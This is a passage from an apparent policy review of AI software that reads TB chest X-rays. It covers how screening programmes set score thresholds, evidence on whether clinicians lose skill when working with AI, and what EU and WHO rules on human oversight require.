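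Even a study of this size can only roughly estimate the effect of a small change in the threshold. If the software behaved as it did in Dhaka, only about three of the 138 people with TB would score between 0.51 and 0.60.

A cheaper design uses stored X-rays from 138 people with TB and 138 without it, and needs far fewer tests. But the images have to come from people like those the programme will screen. Records from a TB clinic, where patients are sicker, are no use for setting a threshold to screen healthy people in a market.

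Researchers at Google and Stop TB Partnership designed iterative calibration for programmes that can't wait for a full study. The programme starts with a threshold from the literature or the manufacturer and sets a target, such as 90% sensitivity. It then divides the sample size for a full study into rounds, such as five rounds of 1,380 people for a sample of 6,900. After each round, it pools all the results so far and adjusts the threshold. If the target is a certain referral rate or share of positive tests, only flagged people need a test. If the target is a sensitivity, everyone in the sample needs one, so the method spreads the cost of a full study over time but doesn't remove it. Results from early rounds are noisy, so the threshold can change a lot from one round to the next.

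In reactive adjustment, the programme lowers the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if "a considerable number" of people who score below it turn out to have TB, and raises it if too few tests are positive. There is no fixed sample or target, and the guide doesn't define "considerable". Managers can learn about cases below the threshold only if some people who score below it are tested anyway, because they have symptoms or because a radiologist saw something on the X-ray.

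Under "set and forget", the programme picks a threshold and keeps it. Stop TB Partnership doesn't generally recommend this. It concedes that the threshold will work well enough if the local population resembles the one the manufacturer based its recommendation on, but no one would collect the data to check whether it does.

### How a project in Manila chose

Min reports that the team in Tondo thought a full study would be impractical for some programmes and wanted a method with clearer steps than the existing guides. The team's method falls somewhere between iterative calibration and reactive adjustment.

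Between May and October 2022, the radiologists referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, because of their X-rays. To set a threshold, the team ran the same 641 images through CAD4TB version 7 and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold there would have referred as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose 25 instead, to miss fewer cases at first.

Laboratory capacity also limited CAD referrals to 30 a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, or about 35% of them. Fast results mattered because many people in Tondo move often for work and might be gone before a late result arrived. The project bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them.

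Two weeks after the start, the software had referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. The team raised the threshold from 25 to 28, at which the software would have referred 29 of them, four fewer. With a sample of 88, the true referral rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 27% to 48%, so the team couldn't have known that 25 was too low. But the new threshold worked well. Over the next eight months, the project screened 7,994 people and the referral rate stayed at 32–34%.

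The team then looked at which scores the positive tests came from. The table uses the project's figures for everyone who scored 28 or more before the next change.

| Score | Tests | Cases found | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–31 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| 32–39 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 40–49 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 50–59 | 215 | 39 | 6 |
| 60 and over | 639 | 252 | 3 |

In July 2023, the team raised the threshold to 32, giving up seven of 340 known cases to save 402 tests. The laboratory hadn't forced this change, since referrals were already below its limit. The team thought the tests could do more good elsewhere. In terms of the rule, it had decided that finding a case was worth about 30 tests but not 57, which is close to the 50 that Sung and colleagues used. (The seven cases are a small number, and some of those people might have given sputum anyway, because the project also asked for it from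 anyone with symptoms.)

The team rejected the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, which would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%), or one case for every 18 tests saved. Min's discussion gives the loss as 15.5%, but that figure covers only the additional cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.

After the change to 32, the referral rate fell to 24.7%, and the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The new threshold explains little of the drop in positive tests, because losing 2% of cases would have lowered the share only to 4.8%. Most of the drop must come from chance or from a change in who turned up, but a manager who saw only the share of positive tests might have blamed the threshold.

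The counts for the three thresholds add up to 13,740 people, not the project's reported total of 14,739, and Min doesn't explain the gap. With the smaller total, the 633 cases found over the year would be a yield of 4.6% instead of 4.3%.

### Copying the people the software replaces

The Tondo team matched the radiologists' referral rate so that the laboratory and staff could carry on much as before. But a referral rate also implies a judgement about how many tests are worth running to find one case, which the radiologists may never have made deliberately. People who read X-rays have thresholds even if they never express them as numbers. The three radiologists in Dhaka sorted X-rays into four groups, and their sensitivity depended on which groups counted as a flag. It was 38.9% if only "highly suggestive of TB" counted, and 95.0%, with a specificity of 45.7%, if any abnormality did.

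Software can be set to match radiologists either by finding the same share of TB cases or by referring the same share of patients for testing. In Dhaka, the radiologists called 45% of X-rays either highly suggestive of TB or possibly TB, and these included 88.5% of the cases. Based on figures from Qin and colleagues, setting qXR to find the same share of cases would have required about 2,860 fewer tests among the 23,954 patients. Setting it to refer nearly the same share of patients (46%) would have found 95% of cases, or about 240 more people with TB. If the software is more accurate than the readers, someone has to decide whether to use that advantage to run fewer tests or to find more people with TB.

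Tondo gave the benefit to the patients by matching the referral rate. Its size is unclear because Min doesn't report how many of the radiologists' 224 referrals had TB, or how many of the same people scored above the threshold.

The method also depends on the readers having a sensible referral rate. Tondo's radiologists worked for a project looking for TB, and they referred a third of the people they saw. The radiologists in Yichang named TB in only 0.7% of their reports. Software set to flag equally few patients would have caught at most 189 confirmed cases, compared with 229 at its maker's threshold. Matching the radiologists' rate would therefore have lost much of the benefit of replacing them with better software.

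*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* predicts that public programmes, which have tight budgets, will tend to favour a threshold at which the software performs as well as an expert radiologist. It suggests a lower threshold for research programmes, so that they also find TB that is barely visible on an X-ray.

### When the same number stops meaning the same thing

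A threshold is valid only for one version of one product in one population. In the Dhaka data, a threshold of 0.8 gave a sensitivity of 93.0% for JF CXR-1 and 35.4% for InferRead DR, another Chinese product. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a South African comparison of 12 products in which sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 ranged from below 50% to 89.1%.

Buyers may be less likely to expect a change in behaviour from an update to software they already own than from a switch to another brand. Codlin, Vo and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit's software on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom 280 had a positive Xpert result (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). The newer version gave higher scores to people both with and without TB, and the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

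| Lunit version and threshold | Cases found | Tests | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 0.217 | 253 | 1,568 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| Newer, 0.217 | 270 | 2,138 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| Newer, 0.480 | 253 | 1,633 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

A programme that installed the update and kept its threshold would have needed 36% more tests. The newer version had a higher AUC than the older one (0.78 against 0.76), but with the threshold reset to 0.480, it did only about as well. The improvement was in a part of the curve that screening programmes rarely use. Most people in the collection had X-rays that a radiologist had called abnormal, so the rise in tests might be smaller in ordinary screening, where more people have clear lungs.

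CAD4TB's scores moved the other way, falling between versions 6 and 7. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had TB. To reach 90% sensitivity, version 6 needed a threshold of 52 and version 7 a threshold of 21. Version 7 was more accurate, with 65% specificity at that sensitivity compared with 55% for version 6. But a programme that upgraded and kept its threshold at 52 would have missed some of the TB cases it used to find.

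According to preliminary figures in Stop TB Partnership training slides, version 6 found 97% of cases at a threshold of 50, and version 7 found 90%. At a threshold of 70, version 7 found more, with 85% compared with 80% for version 6. A programme therefore can't predict the effect of an update just from knowing whether scores have gone up or down on average.

An update that raises scores is much easier to notice than one that lowers them, because samples pile up in the laboratory and someone complains. When scores fall, the laboratory has less work and a larger share of its tests come back positive, so the programme looks more efficient while it misses more people. Codlin and colleagues found that developers had given little guidance on what changes between versions or how to adjust. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, call for caution by users and regulation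 by authorities.

The threshold a programme needs also varies between countries. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 7 needed a threshold of 29 in South Africa and 19 in Lesotho to catch 90% of cases. Across five X-ray machines, it ranged from 7 to 39, though the machine at 39 had imaged only 17 people with TB, and the machines were in different places with different patients. The threshold was 38 for people who had had TB before and 16 for everyone else. A programme that moves its van across a border or buys a new X-ray machine may need to recalibrate the threshold.

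Programmes can also miss a bad threshold in the data they collect. Stop TB Partnership points out that measured sensitivity is always 100% if only flagged people get a test. This verification bias made Vietnam's physicians look perfect. In Tondo, Min reports a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising a threshold can't find more cases in the same group, so the two figures must describe different groups. Neither can include TB in people with low scores and no symptoms, because they didn't give sputum.

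Chen and colleagues describe a larger project in the Philippines with the same difficulty. Raising qXR's threshold there from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. The true share of missed cases is probably higher at both thresholds, because the project tested few of the people whom the software had cleared.

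### Who holds the setting

All five products in the Dhaka study let the user change the threshold, and according to WHO many products come without a recommended threshold. In principle, the TB programme chooses it. Nguyen and colleagues say the programme should base its decision on local priorities, how common TB is and how many tests are available. Stop TB Partnership, in its list of things to monitor, expects the national TB programme or its partner organization to supply the threshold.

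Manufacturers have a lot of influence over the threshold in practice. They decide what a score of 50 means, they can change that with an update, and their recommended threshold is the easiest one to adopt. Both Chinese studies that compared CAD with radiologists' reports used the manufacturer's threshold of 0.35. Chen and colleagues want every evaluation to disclose who picked the threshold, and programmes to keep using the software version they have calibrated until they have tested the next one alongside it.

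Organizations with research staff can more easily choose their own threshold. In Tondo, Médecins Sans Frontières set the threshold after working out with the city's health department how many samples the laboratories could take. In Uganda, the researchers started at qXR's recommended 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly because they had tests to spare for research. A district clinic with one clinical officer could hardly do the same. Neither project let the staff on duty choose the threshold.

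But staff who can veto a referral apply a threshold of their own. In Vietnam, where physicians rejected more than half of the flags, the programme was in effect far stricter than its official setting, by an amount that nobody had chosen and that probably varied between physicians. A veto differs somewhat from a higher threshold, because a physician can take account of a patient's cough or a button on the X-ray. But before adopting its stricter threshold, the Tondo team could estimate that it would miss seven cases and avoid 402 tests. No one can make that estimate for physicians' vetoes unless the people they turn away are tested too.

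Choosing a threshold also requires different skills from reading an X-ray, so a programme manager who reads X-rays less accurately than the software is not at a disadvantage. A manager who can't tell an old scar from active TB may still know exactly how many cartridges are in the store, how long results take and how common TB is in the district.

How many tests it is worth running to find one case is a question of values, and none of that knowledge settles it. Chen and colleagues argue that the affected communities should help answer it. The Tondo team interviewed health workers, project staff and officials about its threshold, but not the people it screened.

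## Do staff lose the skill to check the software?

Anyone who is supposed to notice CAD's mistakes must be able to read an X-ray, though a manager can choose a threshold without that skill. Working with CAD every day might weaken it. No known published study measures whether this happens to people who read X-rays for TB. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 for studies of doctors who use AI in diagnosis, and relied on one study, of colonoscopy in Poland, for evidence of lost skill. At least three other studies exist, two on colonoscopy and one on chest CT scans. Together, the four studies give some evidence of a temporary drop in what doctors find without AI, but no evidence of a lasting loss.

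### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Deskilling here means a measurable loss of unaided skill in people who work with an automated aid. A clinical officer who starts work in a clinic that already has CAD may never learn to read X-rays well, which is a different problem because there was no skill to lose. CAD could also teach its users, who see its score and coloured markings on thousands of images, or they may just accept its answers and learn nothing.

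To tell these apart, researchers could have staff read the same set of X-rays before CAD arrives, while it is in use and after it has been switched off, each time without seeing CAD's scores. Every patient in the set would have laboratory results to check the readings against. A similar group who never used CAD would read the X-rays too, since people also get better with practice.

| What happened | Unaided accuracy after a year with CAD |
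|---|---|
| Deskilling | Lower than before |
| Skill never acquired | Still low, while similar trainees without CAD have improved |
| Learning from CAD | Higher than before, and by more than in the group without CAD |
| Deference without learning | Unchanged, although staff agree with CAD more often when they can see its score |

The set needs many X-rays from people with TB and many from people without it, so that nobody mistakes a reader who has only become stricter for one who has lost skill.

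Comparing people's readings with and without AI at one point in time can show how much the AI helps or misleads them while it is on, but not how months of using it affect their unaided reading. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, where eight radiology residents scored 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their usual system.

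The Zhongmu study nearly had a baseline for TB, because the township radiologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the software's result. Retesting them on the same images after they had used the software for a year would have shown whether their skill had changed.

### A fall in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

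Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

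A change in the patients is a more likely explanation. Later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The people from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded.

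The doctors may also have been rushing more. Doctors who rush find fewer adenomas even if their skill hasn't changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

The results with the AI switched on are also evidence against a simple loss of skill. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Either the AI made up for only half of a real loss of skill, or something else lowered detection on all days and the AI helped a little.

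The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, in line with the 21% fall in the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* includes this average among the measures that didn't fall significantly, and argues that they are hard to square with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak, because the average missed significance only by being noisier than the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the study couldn't have ruled out a fall of nearly half.

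Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in attention, which can fall and recover much faster than skill. They also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change over a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in three months.

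In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and put their effort into other parts. They consider this unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that people need when the tool fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only well-designed trials could settle the matter.

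### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

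| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they kept little of the gain afterwards. Their average was higher in the last phase than in the first mostly because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for who did each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly in any phase.

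Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But their figures are consistent with a fall of up to about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study also had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors took part for around two years, long enough to improve through practice alone. If they would have improved without AI, the lack of change could mean that AI kept them from improving.

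The two studies may still be compatible. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone.

A Japanese hospital kept AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there, performed by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). They found no decline in adenoma detection in the rooms without AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better even when working without it, but those who were poor at it did not change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is favourable but notes that the study covered one hospital and that the team included developers of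 the AI. If the pattern holds for X-rays, staff who read them poorly would be the least likely to learn from CAD.

The study closest to TB screening, and to the test described above, is *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). Three senior radiologists first read 980 chest CT scans before they had any AI for such scans, and reported nodules, which are small spots on the lung, in 37.8% of them. After about 26 months of using AI to find nodules, they reread the same scans without it and reported nodules in 26.5%. After three months of working without AI, they read the scans again and reported nodules in 43.2%.

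The same radiologists read the same scans each time, so different patients can't explain the drop. But nobody established which scans really contained nodules, and most of the change involved spots of 5 mm or less. The radiologists may have missed real nodules the second time, or stopped reporting tiny spots that didn't matter. The first readings were also clinical reports on patients, while the later ones were for a study. By the third reading, the radiologists had seen the scans only three months before. If the drop was real, the recovery suggests that they had got out of the habit of searching and picked it up again.

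None of the four studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it. Sánchez calls the Polish result a "signal", the review's term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

### What TB staff say

TB staff have described how CAD changed their work, but their accounts are not evidence about their skill. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 interviews and three focus groups from the screening project in Tondo. They were held between January and April 2023, when the software had been in use for about three months. Eight of the people interviewed ran or worked on the project, including its radiologists and TB doctor.

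Before the software, the radiologists read every X-ray. Afterwards they read only those that scored above the threshold, about a third of the total at that time. They welcomed the lighter workload, but some missed the authority to decide who got a test. They still felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to be able to override results they thought were wrong. One wished for the power to test people who scored below the threshold, but added that this "uses resources, so maybe not."

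The radiologists also had to write reports on X-rays that the software had flagged but that looked normal to them. One admitted to sometimes ticking the software's suggested finding "even though I don't agree". This radiologist's forms would have shown growing agreement with the software, which a reviewer might have mistaken for learning.

Others felt they were learning. One called the software "very didactic", and staff who had never worked with X-rays said the coloured markings helped them see what was wrong. When the software disagreed with them, they looked at the image more carefully. But the markings could also confuse people. Two X-rays with scores of 94 and 95 had very different patterns of colour, and trainers had to stress that referrals should depend on the score. A staff member who had taken a course in reading chest X-rays found the course very helpful, because the software gives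 only "colors and the number".

In the published interviews, people complained about losing authority but not about losing skill, though three months may be too short to notice a loss of skill. Clinicians who use AI in other fields have been more explicit. Phillips and colleagues cite interview studies in which they said they worried about relying on it too much and about their skills eroding.

In Vietnam, district physicians' acceptance of the software's flags rose from 30% to 52% in nine months, which Innes and colleagues credited to training. Acceptance would rise whether physicians had learned to recognize TB or had learned only that their supervisors wanted more agreement. Over the same period, they also flagged fewer people the software had not flagged. This fits both explanations too, since better readers would raise fewer false alarms and deferential ones would drop suspicions that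 the software's result didn't support. Hiding the score on a random sample of X-rays until the physician had recorded an opinion would have separated the two explanations. If the physicians had learned to recognize TB, their hidden-score readings would have become more accurate.

### How much is there to lose?

In a clinic where staff were never very good at reading X-rays, losing the software leads to more missed cases than losing some skill. In Zhongmu, the software found 92% of the cases that the expert panel identified, and the township radiologists found 33%. If 1,000 people with TB come to clinics like these in a year, and power cuts or breakdowns put the software out of action 5% of the time, about 50 of them will come while it is down. The software would have found 46 of them. The radiologists would find 16, or 13 if they had lost a fifth of their detection rate, as the Polish doctors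 seemed to. The outages therefore add 30 missed cases, and the loss of skill adds 3 more. A spare battery would probably do more good than a refresher course, and so might telling staff to refer people more readily when the software is down.

The same proportional loss would matter much more in a very good reader. The expert in Ho Chi Minh City found 95.5% of cases, so finding a fifth fewer would mean missing about 10 more of those 50 people. Losing skill also does more harm if staff can veto referrals, because their mistakes then affect patients every working day.

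Many programmes now risk a lapsed licence, which is worse than a power cut because it can last for months and affect every clinic in a programme at once. If the CT study is a guide, experienced readers would do worst in the first weeks and then recover, but staff who had only ever worked with CAD would have no unaided reading skill to regain.

Children under 15 depend on human readers even when the software works properly. A staff member in Tondo said that TB in children often shows up as enlarged lymph nodes, which the software doesn't seem to detect, so it could entirely miss a child who very likely has TB. Staff can't learn to spot a sign by working with CAD if it never marks that sign. Staff used to trusting low scores could also be falsely reassured if someone runs a child's X-ray through the software anyway.

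Staff who rely on CAD may also miss diseases other than TB. In the same exchange of letters about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will wait for the AI's markings instead of searching the whole bowel, and so miss whatever the AI can't detect. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the AI was on. Similarly, a reader who looks only where CAD has coloured the lungs might overlook an enlarged heart. In an arrangement like Tondo's, the radiologist never sees the X-ray if the TB score is low.

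### Practice and feedback

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", in which staff regularly work or train with the system disabled, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They offer no trial of this, and the existing evidence is mixed. The radiologists in the CT study reported more nodules after three months without AI. But the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after they began using it, and their unaided detection fell. If that drop was a real loss of skill, regular work without AI didn't prevent it.

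Unaided practice on ordinary patients would also teach a TB reader very little. Where 2% of people screened have TB, a reader would have to read 5,000 X-rays to see 100 cases, and without test results wouldn't know which ones they were. A stored set of 200 X-rays with known results, half of them from people with TB, would give practice on as many cases and would also serve as the fixed test the research lacks. One reader's score on 100 cases couldn't reliably show a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, but the pooled scores of ten readers could.

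Xpert results are a convenient source of feedback because programmes already pay for the tests. In Tondo, the team regularly reviewed how many people at each score had tested positive. Phillips and colleagues report that this helped staff trust the software, after they had at first lost confidence in it when it disagreed with the radiologists. Nobody tested whether staff also became better at reading X-rays. To improve, they would need to see each patient's result next to the image and their own earlier opinion. Even then, they would learn only about people who had been tested, and a negative Xpert result doesn't prove that someone is free of TB.

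Evidence from thyroid imaging suggests that studying cases improves unaided reading. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, and their average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. AI assistance then raised it to 75.8%, a larger gain than studying had produced. The improvement from studying came from the 18 radiology residents. The eight readers from other departments, whose position is closer to that of a clinical officer asked to check CAD, did not improve significantly.

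## What do rules requiring human oversight assume?

A programme may give staff the final decision on an X-ray because its managers think a rule requires it. The European Union's AI Act, one of the most detailed laws on the subject, requires that people be able to overrule the software, but not that they read X-rays better than it does or look at every image. WHO's TB documents allow a clinic to have no human reader.

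One way to judge these rules is to apply them to a clinic where the human reader is known to be weaker than the software. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the software finds 90 of every 100 people with TB, the clinical officer finds 60, and their errors are independent. The clinic finds 54 if the officer can cancel the software's referrals, and 96 if the officer can only add to them.

### Overseers in the EU's AI Act

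The Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU and organizations that use them there. It doesn't bind clinics in Kenya or Vietnam, but it can affect the products they buy. All three products that WHO reviewed in 2020 had a CE mark, which WHO describes as a sign that a product conforms to European standards.

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that software like CAD is generally "high-risk" under the Act because European device law already requires an outside body to assess it. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the maker to design the product so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the "deployer", here the clinic or TB programme, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. This year's amendments did not change the wording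 of either article, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 14 lists five things that the product must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most of them require no skill in reading X-rays.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example in a TB clinic | Skill at reading X-rays needed? |
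|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Notice that referrals have jumped since an update | No |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | Stay alert to odd results on a busy day | No |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 47 isn't a 47% chance of TB | No |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Test someone with a low score, or cancel a test for someone with a high one | Yes, if the reason is the image; no, if it is a long cough |
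| Interrupt or stop the system | Switch it off and refer people by their symptoms | No |

With some training, the clinical officer could do nearly everything in the table well. The danger is in the fourth row, because Article 14 does not distinguish between an override that adds a test and one that cancels a test.

It is less clear whether the clinic could forbid the officer to cancel referrals. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which suggests the clinic couldn't. But the same article lets deployers organize their own staff, and neither article requires the overseer to be the person on duty. A programme could plausibly let only a district TB coordinator cancel referrals. No court has settled the question, since these articles don't yet apply to medical devices.

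The Act does require people to check individual results in one field, remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 contains no such requirement for medical images.

The requirement in the second row of the table could even make things worse for patients. Article 14 includes a warning about automation bias but not about the opposite mistake of giving the software too little weight, which the radiologists in Zhongmu seem to have made. If the clinic's training covered only automation bias, the officer might reject more of the software's correct flags.

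### What counts as competence?

Article 26 doesn't specify what overseers must be able to do. If they must read X-rays as accurately as the software does, the clinic has to find a better reader, train the one it has or stop using the software. Better readers are scarce, and the evidence on training is modest. Without the software, the clinic would find 60 of every 100 people with TB instead of 90. It would also send fewer healthy people for tests, but that doesn't justify missing 30 more cases.

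The other reading is that the overseer must be competent at overseeing. That person would know whom the software is meant for, check that the X-ray machine works, track the referral rate and know whom to call when something looks wrong. This reading fits the rest of the article better. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic records for at least six months. As far as they control the input data, they must also make sure it suits the system's purpose, which for CAD includes taking a usable X-ray. A manager or a radiographer can do all of this without being able to tell an old scar from active TB.

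Even on this reading, the law gives the clinic little reason to find out whether its staff's overrides help. Deployers must report a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to serious harm. The clinic might have to report a death from TB if the software had cleared the patient, but probably not if the software had flagged the patient and the officer had cancelled the test, because the system worked. Article 26 doesn't require the clinic to test anyone whose flag the officer rejected.

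### When the European rules will apply

In July 2026, the EU passed an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the obligations for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. According to the law's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), products already on the market by the new date will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A CAD update that changes everyone's scores might count as a significant change, but the law doesn't settle that.

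The omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to say which. It may limit Article 14, which requires makers to build in oversight, but not Article 26, which requires clinics to assign competent people to carry it out.

Both duties could still stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would also move it to the more lightly covered part of the AI Act's list of product laws, where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly (European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025)). Taylor Wessing expects that device rules would then become the main framework and the Act would apply only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee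 has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

Meanwhile, the EU has weakened a training duty that already applies. From February 2025, organizations that use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty placed an extra burden on organizations, especially smaller ones. Until 2028, a European clinic could comply with the weaker duty and still have an officer who misunderstands CAD's scores.

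### WHO starts from a weaker reader

When WHO's guideline group reviewed CAD in 2020, it counted in the software's favour that ordinary clinic staff are probably weak at reading X-rays. A clinic that follows the group's recommendation can send everyone who scores above the threshold straight for a sputum test. In the example, that clinic finds 90 of every 100 cases, and the officer's weakness at reading X-rays does no harm.

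WHO's later *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (February 2024) is a draft specification for prequalification, the scheme through which WHO checks the safety and performance of individual medical products. It covers only software intended to replace a human reader and excludes software intended to assist a trained reader, so a manufacturer couldn't make up for a weak product by promising that a doctor would catch its mistakes.

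The draft keeps people in other roles. Trained radiographers, who take the X-rays, must check that the image is good enough and look for foreign bodies, implants or anything else that could mislead the software. The software should also warn them about poor images. Usability studies should assume that the user is not a trained radiologist, and should show that the user can manage what the product requires of them. Article 26 requires the clinic to find someone competent enough for the task, whereas under this part of the draft the manufacturer has to make the task manageable for the staff already there.

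WHO wanted manufacturers to provide evidence mostly about the software alone. They would have to compare the software with laboratory results and with at least three trained radiologists, and describe those radiologists' experience. Agreement between the software and readers would not be enough. For a study that selects people with and without TB, WHO's draft recommends at least 760 people with the disease and more than 1,500 without it. It also suggests considering at least one field study with the intended users, running from recruitment to the decision on treatment.

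But the draft leaves out clinical utility, meaning whether using the software benefits patients in a given setting. It assigns studies of clinical utility to health ministries and programme managers. A programme could therefore buy a product that had passed, add a human reader who can overrule it, and end up with an arrangement that neither the manufacturer nor WHO had assessed.

It isn't clear whether WHO finalized the specification. The six products it approved in June 2025 came through a different route, the assessment by FIND and a WHO advisory group. That assessment also tested the software alone rather than clinic staff using it.

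### Human control without a second reading

WHO's general guidance sounds more demanding. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, published in June 2021, three months after the TB recommendation, says humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. If every X-ray reading is a medical decision, the two documents contradict each other.

Software can read the X-rays under a rule requiring human oversight if that oversight can come before and after the reading. The general guidance uses the term "human warranty", which involves points of human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm. In TB screening, the upstream point is the choice of product and threshold, and the downstream points are the sputum test and the decision to treat. On this view, the clinic complies without having the officer reread X-rays, provided that someone actually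 supervises those points. It would be hard to describe a threshold as human control if nobody has reviewed it since installation.

The Indian Council of Medical Research's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) calls for humans to have complete control over medical decisions and recommends keeping a "human in the loop". This is general ethical guidance and doesn't specify who must sign a CAD result in TB screening. A cautious programme might read it as requiring a doctor's approval before each sputum test. The Delhi project, where most people whom the software flagged went on to a test, could argue that its doctors were in the loop at diagnosis and treatment. Requiring approval before each test would harm patients far more if the approving doctor were poor at reading X-rays.

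### When oversight is a formality

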